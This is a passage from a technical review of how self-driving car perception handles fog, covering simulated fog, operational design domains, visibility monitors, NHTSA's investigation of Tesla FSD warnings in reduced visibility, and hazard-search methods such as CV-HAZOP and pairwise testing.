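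The first set of tests covered 972 combinations: three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with the sign either fully visible or blocked to one of three degrees. Fog and a low sun impaired detection the most. The confidence of YOLOv8, the paper's example detector, fell steadily as the fog thickened, whether or not something blocked the sign.

The individual cases in the paper are weaker evidence about fog than they seem. In one, with moderate fog, rain and darkness, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, and the average confidence did not reach 0.75 until the car was 11 to 12 m away. At 48 km/h, a car covers over 13 m in one second, so a car that took a second to react would reach the sign before it began to brake. But the ambulance accounts for most of the delay. With the same ambulance in clear daylight, the confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 m, which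 is also far too late, so the fog, rain and darkness together reduced the distance by about 2 m.

The team also drove a real car towards a real stop sign, with a person standing partly in front of it. At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car had passed the last point at which it could have stopped comfortably. Vassilev and colleagues say these drives support their simulated results. The drives do support the finding that detectors react late to a partly hidden sign, but they do not test the simulated fog, because the paper reports no fog during them. The team acknowledges that CARLA's weather effects are greatly simplified.

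CARLA also sets fog density as a percentage, not as a visibility in metres. Engineers who know that the detectors perform poorly at 67 per cent fog would still have to measure the visibility at that setting before they could work out how fast a car may drive.

### Fog from learned simulators

A learned simulator uses a neural network instead of a fog formula. Engineers train the network on large numbers of images or videos, and it generates new ones that look similar. Early versions learned to turn clear photos into foggy ones from separate sets of clear and foggy photos, which did not have to show the same scenes. In principle, such a network can learn to reproduce halos, uneven fog and the camera's response without hand-written rules. However, Mohamed and Huang note that these networks generally do not let engineers set the visibility directly.

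In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a much more ambitious system, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the road layout, the other road users or the car's route, and can set the weather, including fog, with a written instruction. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Genie 3's successor, described on Google DeepMind's web page *Genie 4*, can also change the weather on request.

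Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic", but its announcement supports this only with sample videos and interactive views. It includes no measurements of realism and no comparison of detector results in generated and real fog. The company points out that Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos, so the simulator can generate events that no Waymo car has recorded. This is useful for finding failures, but it also makes the generated lidar data harder to check, because Waymo has no recordings of those events to compare it with.

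It is also not enough for simulated fog to look realistic to people. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of images, one from their own simulator and one from Multifog KITTI, and the viewers judged Mohamed and Huang's image more realistic 93 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained detectors on fog from each simulator, using the same distance estimates for both, and then on real fog. The detectors trained first on Mohamed and Huang's fog scored 0.272 and those trained first on Multifog KITTI's scored 0.279, a difference well within the variation between training runs. People notice an odd tint in the sky, which may not matter to a detector, but they could easily overlook a distant car that is slightly too distinct.

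Engineers could use the fog formula to test a learned simulator. Suppose black vehicles at 30 m and 60 m in a generated scene keep 41 and 17 per cent of their contrast. That implies a β of about 0.03 and a visibility of 100 m. If the fog is uniform, a third vehicle at 90 m should then keep about 7 per cent. If it keeps 30 per cent, the generated fog is wrong at the distance that matters for stopping, even if the video looks convincing. Engineers would also have to check that the simulator has not moved or removed a vehicle.

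A better test would use matched clear and foggy recordings, as in the French hall. Waymo's cars drive the same San Francisco streets on clear and foggy days. Engineers could add simulated fog to a clear recording, match the visibility to a real foggy drive along the same street, and compare how far away the perception component first detects parked cars in each.

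## Declaring the allowed conditions and noticing when they end

Developers can state the conditions in which their car may drive itself, which engineers call the *operational design domain* (ODD). A limit such as "only with a visibility of at least 100 m" protects people in fog only if the car or its driver notices that visibility has fallen below it and reacts in time.

### What an ODD contains

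SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation, describes the ODD as the operating conditions for which a developer has specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. The limits can concern the environment, location, time of day, or things that must be present on or absent from the road. Under the standard, the driver of a level 2 car decides whether the conditions suit the system. From level 3 upwards, the system must not start outside its ODD and must detect when it is about to leave it.

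A second standard, ISO 34503, gives developers a common list of attributes for describing an ODD. It groups them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions and moving road users. The environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow and light. Fog is listed under "particulates", with dust, smoke and volcanic ash. An advantage of the list over a collection of images is that developers who work through it have to decide how to treat fog, although they still have to choose the visibility limit in metres themselves.

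Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, show how to derive such a number. They start from everything the car could meet on the road, which they call the operational domain, and remove the parts where its sensors fall short of what the law requires. In their example, a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car travelling at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 m ahead. In the CARLA simulator, they measured a camera's detection range as 204.8 m by day but only 135.0 m at night. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 m. They therefore propose a restriction for the car with only a camera: "The system shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h."

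Taken literally, this sentence bans night driving at every speed up to 130 km/h. The measurements support a weaker restriction, because the regulation sets different ranges for different speeds and 135 m may be enough at some speeds. Eichenseer and colleagues recommend the same kind of analysis for fog but did not carry it out. CARLA would be the wrong simulator for that analysis because its simulated lidar keeps its full range in fog. The resulting ODD would allow drives that a real lidar could not support.

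### Writing a limit on visibility

Since "dense fog" has no agreed meaning, the limit should be in metres and depend on the car's speed. The limits below are rounded down. They use the earlier braking assumptions for a damp road and assume the obstacle is a stopped grey car half as bright as the fog.

| Visibility over the next 200 m of road | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m or more | 120 km/h |
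| 100 to 150 m | 95 km/h |
| 75 to 100 m | 80 km/h |
| 50 to 75 m | 65 km/h |
| Below 50 m | The system does not drive |

With limits like these, a car can often return to its ODD by slowing down. The limits refer to the next 200 m because the car may be approaching a bank of fog. Engineers also need a rule for visibility that hovers around 75 m, or the car will keep speeding up and slowing down. They might let it speed up only after the visibility has stayed above 90 m for a minute.

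An ODD should also state how to treat conditions it does not mention. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents an ODD in the style of ISO 34503 for a camera-based object detector. It includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather but does not mention fog. Fog is outside this ODD if the car may drive only in listed conditions, but inside it if the car may drive in any condition that is not excluded. The stricter reading is safer but harder for the car to follow, because the car must recognise any weather missing from the list, including kinds nobody thought of.

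The same ODD excludes some images for poor "visibility", which it defines by the brightness, contrast and clearness of the camera image. One excluded case has the values 18.167, 2.18 and 0.12. A program can compute these figures easily, but a driver can't check them against a weather report, and they don't measure how far ahead the car can see.

### A promise that fog cannot break

A developer's safety claim usually has the form

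G (inside ODD → safe)

where the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". In logic, such a statement is false only if the first part is true and the second is false. When the car is in fog and the ODD excludes fog, the first part is false, so the claim holds whatever the car does. It holds if the car stops on the hard shoulder and it holds if the car hits a lorry at 120 km/h. Logicians say that the claim is trivially satisfied.

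A developer can also make the claim easier to satisfy by shrinking the ODD. An ODD that allows only dry summer afternoons on one empty road would make almost any car "safe within its ODD". This is a good reason to keep a car out of conditions it can't handle, but only if the car actually stays out of them. Engineers therefore need a second requirement for what happens outside:

G (outside ODD → F (safe state within T seconds))

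In words, whenever the conditions leave the ODD, the car reaches a safe state within T seconds. A safe state could mean that the car has slowed down enough for the fog, handed over to an alert driver, or parked.

The requirement's "outside ODD" condition has to refer to the real weather, and testers need their own measurement of visibility to check it. Replacing the condition with "the car has detected that it is outside its ODD" would let engineers read it from the car's own records, but it would also bring the problem back, because a car that never notices the fog would trivially satisfy the requirement.

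The choice of T depends on how far the car travels in the meantime. Suppose a car at 108 km/h approaches fog with a visibility of 60 m, for which the maximum speed in the table is 65 km/h. If the car takes two seconds to recognise the fog and then slows gently, by 3 m/s every second, it needs six seconds and about 156 m in total to reach 65 km/h. It has to start before it reaches the fog, or it will be driving too fast for the visibility during those six seconds. If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone and take control, the car travels 300 m in that time at its original speed.

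### How a car can recognise fog

A *run-time monitor* is software that checks during the drive whether the assumed conditions still hold. A monitor for fog could use a weather service, a dedicated visibility sensor or the car's own camera. Weather services are cheap but can miss a bank of fog a few hundred metres long.

With a camera, the monitor can use the fog formula in reverse. It picks two similar lane markings at known distances, measures the contrast of each with the road and calculates

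β = ln(near contrast / far contrast) / (far distance − near distance)

If a marking at 20 m has four times the contrast of one at 50 m, β is 0.046 per metre and the visibility is 65 m. The monitor compares this visibility with the limits in the ODD and starts a response if the car is driving too fast.

The calculation assumes that the two markings would look equally distinct in clear air. If the true visibility is 50 m but the nearer marking is worn to half its usual contrast, the monitor calculates a visibility of 81 m and allows 80 km/h instead of 65 km/h. If the farther marking is worn, the monitor reports fog on a clear day. The monitor cannot calculate visibility on a road with no markings.

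Recognising fog is therefore itself a perception task, and it needs its own specification and assumed conditions. Engineers might require the reported visibility to be within 20 per cent of the true value in daylight, on roads with intact markings. They would then have to consider night, snow on the road and droplets on the lens. The task is still easier than finding every vehicle and pedestrian, because the output is a single number, testers can check it with a visibility meter, and fog usually changes slowly enough for the monitor to average over many images. The monitor can also err on the side of caution by reporting less visibility than it has measured, an option that an object detector doesn't have.

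### Missed fog, false alarms and what the car does next

Making a monitor more sensitive to fog also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose fog occurs in 1 per cent of driving time, and a monitor detects it in 95 per cent of foggy minutes but also raises an alarm in 2 per cent of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it misses five of the 100 foggy minutes and raises 198 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms are false. If engineers lower the threshold so that the monitor misses only one foggy minute but raises an alarm in 10 per cent of clear ones, there are 990 false alarms. Drivers who receive that many will start to ignore them.

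The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds. Slowing from 120 to 95 km/h adds only a few minutes to a trip, so a monitor can trigger it on weak evidence. Handing over to the driver needs better evidence, because it interrupts someone who may not be ready. Stopping needs the strongest evidence, because other drivers may not see a car stopped in its lane in fog and may hit it. Engineers can combine the three responses by having the car slow down at the first sign of fog, ask the driver to take over if the fog thickens, and pull off the road if nobody responds.

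Some cars have no driver who can take over. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can brake if the car recognises fog too late.

### A monitor that missed every hazard

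*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests a monitor whose rules people can read. The monitor uses the driving conditions to predict whether the detector, YOLOv5, is likely to miss an object. If so, the car should not rely on the detector's output. The monitor receives eight facts about each image: the weather, the type of street, the time of day, scores for brightness, clearness and contrast, whether the image is blurry, and whether it is low in contrast.

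The training program sorts the images into groups with similar conditions and finds a typical example of each. It measures how well a new image fits a group by

fit = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

where the distance is between the new image's conditions and those of the typical example, and the spread describes how much the group varies. An image one spread away has a fit of 0.5, and one three spreads away has a fit of 0.1. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable (or unreliable)". From 6,127 images, the program formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One was a dark city street at night in clear weather, and the other a city street on an overcast day. This is called a fuzzy monitor because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree.

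The researchers compared it with four alternatives on separate images, after removing the 13 per cent that fell outside their ODD. For this test they counted only hazardous misses, where the detector overlooked a car in the region directly ahead. All figures are shares of the images.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses let through | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
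| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The neural network caught most of the hazards because it raised an alarm on most images, including more than three-quarters of the harmless ones, which would make the car almost unusable. The fuzzy monitor rarely raised a needless alarm, but it caught none of the hazards. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have done slightly better, since it would also have caught no hazards but would have raised no needless alarms.

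The paper concludes that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without making the car much less available, and these figures support only the part about availability. The researchers explain the low safety gain by the fact that the detector was already working in conditions that suit it. This is partly fair, since half a per cent of the images is only about a dozen. But when they counted every missed object, hazardous or not, the detector missed something in about 41 per cent of the images, and the fuzzy monitor caught roughly one in 24 of these. Random guessing caught half. (The comparison is also rough. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector's errors don't depend on the monitor, but the totals range from 0.38 to 0.57 per cent.)

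The study's safety calculation for the permitted conditions is too pessimistic to be useful. It uses a miss rate of 23 per cent, assumes a stopped car every 500 m and counts every miss in a single image as a crash, which gives one crash every 2.2 km. In the study's own scenario, a crash requires 14 consecutive misses, so the true rate would be far lower, but the calculation can't show how much lower.

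For fog, the most important limitation is that the monitor never had to recognise the weather, because people had labelled it in each image in advance. The researchers also assumed that separate software, which they did not build, would detect when the car leaves its ODD. The car on the foggy motorway would need that software to detect that it had left its ODD.

### Tesla's warnings in reduced visibility

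A current US investigation concerns a monitor of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

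On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

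In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed the defect to Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings with late or absent warnings. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the warning system failed when it was most needed.

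Tesla introduced the monitor when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

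There may also be more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office also wrote to NHTSA that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment.

These documents group fog with sun glare and airborne dust and give no separate count for it, so the nine crashes show that Tesla's warnings can fail in reduced visibility but not how often they fail in fog. The three conditions also call for different remedies. Glare overwhelms part of the image while the sun is in front of the car, and it can end when the car turns. Dust makes distant objects fainter, much as fog does, but a gust of wind can raise it within seconds. In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting",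 which, according to NHTSA, it described as eliminating the performance loss from glare. A camera that records finer differences in light might also pick out slightly more through fog, but it cannot recover light that the fog has already scattered away.

Tesla has publicly described FSD as able to handle a much broader range of conditions than its warnings suggest. NHTSA quotes several of these statements in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If these statements define the ODD, fog is inside it, and a crash in fog is a fault in the system. Tesla can answer that it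 tells drivers on its website to supervise actively, and that at level 2 the driver has to judge the conditions. But NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see well enough.

In much of the letter, the regulator in effect asks for the monitor's specification. It asks which conditions the system can recognise, how long it takes to recognise them, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and which confidence value triggers the warning. It also asks for the greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many scenes in the training data contain fog, dust or glare. Tesla must also list any conditions that the system cannot recognise, but it can list only the ones it knows about.

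Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed fog and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks why. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but an inattentive driver is more likely to overlook a real warning. NHTSA also asks about any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases.

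Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the crashes, the driver alerts and the false alarms. By early October 2026, the regulator had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case. The public may never see most of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were either fully redacted or requests for redaction. One of Tesla's requests, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), concerns data on eight incidents.

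### Cameras alone or more sensors

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. The document's contents are not public, so Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, is guessing from the title.

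Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk has given for using only cameras. He says that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough, and that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information. In private messages published by Electrek, he conceded that vision combined with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone but said that no such radar existed, and Electrek's editor replied that it did.

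The comparison with people is weak for fog, because human drivers have more accidents in it. At best it shows that a camera-only car could drive about as well as a careful person who slows down. The argument about radar noise is stronger. Older car radars locate objects only roughly, so a stopped car can be hard to tell from a bridge or a road sign. Suppose a camera causes needless braking once every 10,000 km and such a radar does so once every 100 km. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle will brake needlessly about 101 times in 10,000 km. If it brakes only when both detect one, it will miss every vehicle that the camera misses, so the radar won't help in fog.

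Engineers can avoid this choice by weighting each sensor according to the conditions. In clear air, the car relies mainly on the camera. In fog, the camera receives almost no signal from a vehicle at 90 m, so the radar can hardly make the camera's information worse. But the car can change the weights only if it has detected the fog, so this solution also depends on the monitor.

Radar works better than lidar in fog because its wavelength is longer. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. Car radar waves are about 4 mm long and pass the droplets almost undisturbed, but lidar light has a wavelength shorter than the droplets are wide, so they scatter it. In thick fog, lidar loses almost all of the light returning from distant objects, so Jalopnik is right that low visibility has little effect on radar but wrong to say the same of lidar. There is better evidence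 for lidar in darkness. In the simulation by Eichenseer and colleagues, it restored most of the range that the camera lost at night.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they need neither headlights nor daylight. Segonne and Duthon's use of one in their test hall supports using thermal cameras in practice, but only for warm people less than 20 m away. Fog scatters heat radiation too, and a lorry that has stood in the cold for hours may be hardly warmer than the road.

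An extra sensor can also improve the monitor. If the radar detects a large object at 90 m and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down even before identifying which. This check doesn't require a definition of fog, and it would work equally well for dust, smoke or a dirty lens. It fails when both sensors miss the same object.

A car with only cameras can drive safely in fog if it detects the fog in time and keeps to the table's limits, such as 65 km/h at a visibility of 50 m. A radar that reliably detected stopped vehicles at 90 m would let the car avoid them at 108 km/h, though the car still could not read the lane markings at that distance. Extra sensors therefore let a car drive faster in fog and give it another way to detect obstacles when the monitor detects the fog late.

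## Searching for conditions nobody listed

A speed limit for fog, or a monitor that recognises it, helps only if somebody has thought of fog. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, asks developers to search for hazards they have not yet thought of. It deals with hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as the crash on the foggy motorway. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples:

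| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A white truck against a bright sky, after a crash has shown that the camera can miss it | A stopped car 90 m ahead in clear air |
| Unknown | A stopped car in fog, if no engineer has considered fog | A hot-air balloon over a nearby field, which no engineer has considered and the car rightly ignores |

A scenario is unknown if the developer's analysis does not include it. A stopped car in fog is an unknown scenario for a company whose engineers considered only clear air, even though every driver knows about fog. Once an engineer thinks of it, it becomes a known hazardous scenario. The company can then lower the self-driving car's speed, add a sensor or exclude fog from the ODD, and test whether the change makes the scenario safe enough.

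Under the standard, developers should find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as they reasonably can and show that the rest pose an acceptably low risk. They do not have to prove that none remain, because nobody could. The standard suggests ways to search but leaves the choice to the developer.

### How a checklist arrives at fog

The chemical industry developed one search method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in the early 1970s. A team goes through a plant part by part and combines the properties of each part with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, where combining "flow" with "too much" prompts the team to ask what happens if too much liquid passes through. The paper adds that the method needs adapting for vehicles because it has no guide words for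 the tasks of a self-driving car.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred it to fault trees, which start from a known accident, such as hitting the car ahead, and work back to the causes. HAZOP requires less knowledge at the start, and the guide words help people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

Their model follows light from its source to the software's output. It has seven parts: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters in total. The experts combined each parameter with 17 guide words, ten of which concern space and time, to get 884 combinations. For each combination, they wrote down what it could mean, its consequences and the hazard that could result. This took nine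 experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 meaningful entries.

Entry 183 leads to fog as follows:

1. The part is the medium, which on a road is the air.
2. The parameter is its transparency.
3. The guide word "less" gives the meaning: the medium is optically thicker than expected.
4. As a consequence, less light passes through.
5. The hazard is that the algorithm makes mistakes because the contrast is lower than expected.

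*CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list, has 1,470 rows, numbered 0 to 1,469, but fewer separate hazards. A single deviation often takes up several rows, many rows only refer to others, and a few contain only the word "MISSING".

Other rows also lead to fog. In one, "more" particles in the medium scatter the light and reduce visibility. Another lists a "fog effect" for particles about as large as the wavelength of light. Fog droplets are roughly 20 times larger than the wavelength of visible light, so the row for particles bigger than the wavelength fits them better. The row for a medium similar in colour to a nearby object fits a white lorry in fog. This overlap is useful because a team that dismisses one row will probably still come across fog in another.

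Someone still has to translate the entries into road conditions, since "optically thicker than expected" could also describe smoke or dirty water. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) report that analysts differed considerably in how they interpreted the same generic entry. The researchers therefore wrote a version of the list specifically for stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras. In that version, entry 183 became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

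### Finding gaps in test images

The 2017 team reduced about 750 generic entries to 117 specific ones and looked for an example of each in five collections of test images. They found usable examples of 48 hazards, while 50 appeared in none of the collections. (The other 19 were presumably cases in which the examples were too small, lacked measured distances or divided the experts.)

Fog was among the hazards they found, but a related hazard was missing, in which half the scene is full of particles and the other half has none. A camera at the edge of a fog bank records something close to this, and simulators with uniform fog cannot reproduce it either. A plain search for "fog" would have found foggy images without revealing that this case was missing.

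One good example was enough for a hazard to count as found. An image with 200 m visibility would therefore count as much as one with 50 m, although a car at 108 km/h can stop in time only in the first case. Zendel and colleagues recommend also making each hazard gradually worse until the algorithm fails.

There is some evidence that the listed hazards matter. In the original study, the researchers marked the areas of test images where they had found a hazard, then ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The share of wrong pixels in these areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image. This supports the hazards that experts listed, but it cannot reveal those they left out. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023) extends the approach to cameras and lidar together.

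### Starting from what degrades a camera

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts with practical experience of what goes wrong with car cameras, whereas CV-HAZOP starts with the physics of an image. It builds on an earlier list of 30 factors that degrade a camera, sorted into five types: differences between manufactured units, ageing, use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Experts decide which factors matter for the task, divide each into a few states and note which factors depend on each other. A lens, for example, can have no significant scratch, a tolerable one or one that impairs detection.

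The team then applies *situation coverage*, which means listing the possible combinations of states in a grid and using it to check which ones the requirements or tests include. The six "use" factors have 144 combinations, 108 of which the team considers feasible. Each row of the grid completes a requirement by adding the assumed conditions to it. In the paper's example, a car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under the conditions in a given row.

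To keep the grids manageable, Shahbeigi and colleagues combine factors only within each type. As a result, no row combines a scratched lens (a "use" factor) with low light (an "environment" factor), although headlights shining on a scratched lens at night are an obvious hazard. The five grids have 252 rows in total. Combining them with one another would give about 80.6 million rows, and the researchers leave the choice of the most important ones to future work.

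Fog is not among the 22 factors in the paper's table, which covers damage and disturbance to the camera. Fog changes the light before it reaches the camera, so a team could follow the method and never consider fog unless it added weather separately. The paper excludes faults that only delay or drop images because they do not change what an image shows, but a car at 108 km/h travels 15 m in half a second without a new image. The method is untested, as the paper only illustrates what the experts might contribute.

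### Nearly ten million combinations

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests using all the hazards in CV-HAZOP as a measure of how thorough a test set is, but warns that the number of combinations explodes. Suppose engineers choose ten factors, such as visibility, the height of the sun and the type of vehicle ahead, and give each one five levels. There are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

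combinations. If each takes a minute to simulate, one simulator needs more than 18 years. A thousand simulators would finish in about a week, so ten factors are still feasible for a large company. With 15 factors, the same thousand simulators would need 58 years. Even then, they would not have tried a visibility of 60 m if the chosen levels were 50 and 75 m.

Pairwise testing is a much cheaper alternative. It requires only that every level of each factor appear together with every level of each other factor in at least one test. Visibility and sun height alone have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, and a test can contain only one of them, so engineers need at least 25 tests. (Exactly 25 can be enough for up to six factors with five levels each. For ten, they need a few dozen.)

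This works well when a failure depends on one or two unusual conditions, but it can miss a failure that depends on three. Suppose a white lorry has stopped just inside a fog bank, with a low sun behind the approaching car. The sun lights up the lorry's rear doors and the front of the fog bank until they are about equally bright, and the camera cannot tell them apart. A set of pairwise tests might include these three drives instead:

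| Air | Sun | Vehicle ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog bank | Low | Black car | Pass: the car is dark against the fog |
| Fog bank | High | White lorry | Pass: the rear doors are in shade and look grey |
| Clear | Low | White lorry | Pass: the lorry is bright against the road |

Tests have covered every pair of the three conditions, and the car has passed each time. Nothing in the results suggests that all three together cause a crash.

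This method leaves most combinations of three conditions untested. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, each with 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of levels, for a total of 15,000. One test covers 120 of them, so 40 tests can cover at most 4,800, or 32 per cent. Engineers could require the tests to cover every combination of three, which takes at least 125 tests, but they could still miss a failure that depends on four conditions.

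Extra runs are easy to add in simulation, so engineers can mix the factors at random. If every level is equally likely, 500 random tests have a 98 per cent chance of including the white lorry in the fog bank under a low sun. Ten thousand tests have a 96 per cent chance of including any particular combination of five levels. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) recommends mixing many kinds of risk in this way. One of his examples is a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. Hollander is the chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells tools for such tests, but the probabilities above support his recommendation.

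Random mixing and guided falsification both use only factors that someone has chosen. Hollander also advises testing at the edge of the ODD, for example by having snow start to fall on a car that isn't allowed to drive in snow. By the same reasoning, engineers should keep fog in the list of factors even when the ODD excludes it.

### Searching recorded drives

Recordings from cars on the road can contain conditions that no engineer chose, but these are hard to find. Suppose fog takes up 1 per cent of driving time, and a stopped vehicle appears in the lane ahead once every 10,000 minutes. If the two are independent, a million minutes of recordings contain about one stopped vehicle in fog. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, records that much in under two days, but nobody can watch it all.

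Engineers therefore use software to search, or "mine", the recordings. One practitioner interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of animals on the road, which appear so rarely that engineers need a way to find images of them before people can mark those images for training. The practitioner also described collecting more images from parts of the ODD where the network does badly, such as night or snow.

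Searching for "fog" or "animals" finds more examples of a condition somebody has already named. To find unnamed conditions, engineers can search for signs of trouble, such as the driver braking hard while the perception component reported an empty road, or the radar detecting an object that the camera missed. Software can also find misses by checking earlier images of an object the component detected late. If the component first detects a parked lorry at 60 m, the lorry must have been there when the car was 90 m away, so the software can collect the earlier images as misses. When engineers look at a few hundred such misses, they may notice a shared feature, such as many of the images being grey.

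These searches miss events that leave no sign in the recordings, and the recordings cover only the places and weather in which the cars have driven. A fleet that stays parked on foggy days provides no recordings of driving in fog. Searches can also miss relevant cases that are poorly labeled, which Tesla gave as one reason its list of crashes was incomplete.

Engineers must also keep the images they find for training apart from those they use for testing. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that if the two sets are correlated, the test overestimates how well a network will handle new situations. If engineers randomly divide 500 images from one foggy drive, both sets will show almost the same road, and the network could pass the test by recognising it.

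### What practitioners find difficult

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. Scenarios and rare cases came up in six sessions. Participants regarded rare cases as crucial for safety but hard to specify, because studying how the data is distributed may not reveal them. One said that cars will end up in situations no one could predict, and doubted that neural networks would handle them as well as people do.

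Several described working in the opposite order from a traditional project. They start with rough requirements, test the car, and learn from the results how they want it to behave. In 2025, Hollander described much the same practice for cars that learn to drive by imitating people. Their developers begin with almost no specification and add scenarios and checks as they find problems. This approach can uncover a missing condition only after a test or drive happens to include it.

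Rare cases also cause disagreement among the people who mark the images. One participant asked which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes. In fog, one person may mark a barely visible lorry and another may leave it out. Reporting the lorry would then be correct by the first person's marking but a false alarm by the second's. To test a component in fog, engineers therefore need foggy images and either a rule for what counts as visible or a second sensor that shows what was there, such as the thermal camera in the French fog hall.

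The practitioners also had trouble with ODD exit detection, which means recognising that the car has left its ODD. The developer has to specify what the car should detect, how it should do so and how accurately. For fog, the car relies on the visibility monitor, which has its own assumed conditions. The developer can't specify a dedicated detector for a condition nobody listed.

The researchers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so the interviews show that these difficulties exist but not how common they are. The participants' jobs ranged from safety engineering to image labelling, so the complaints are less likely to reflect the habits of a single team.

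### Full coverage of an incomplete list

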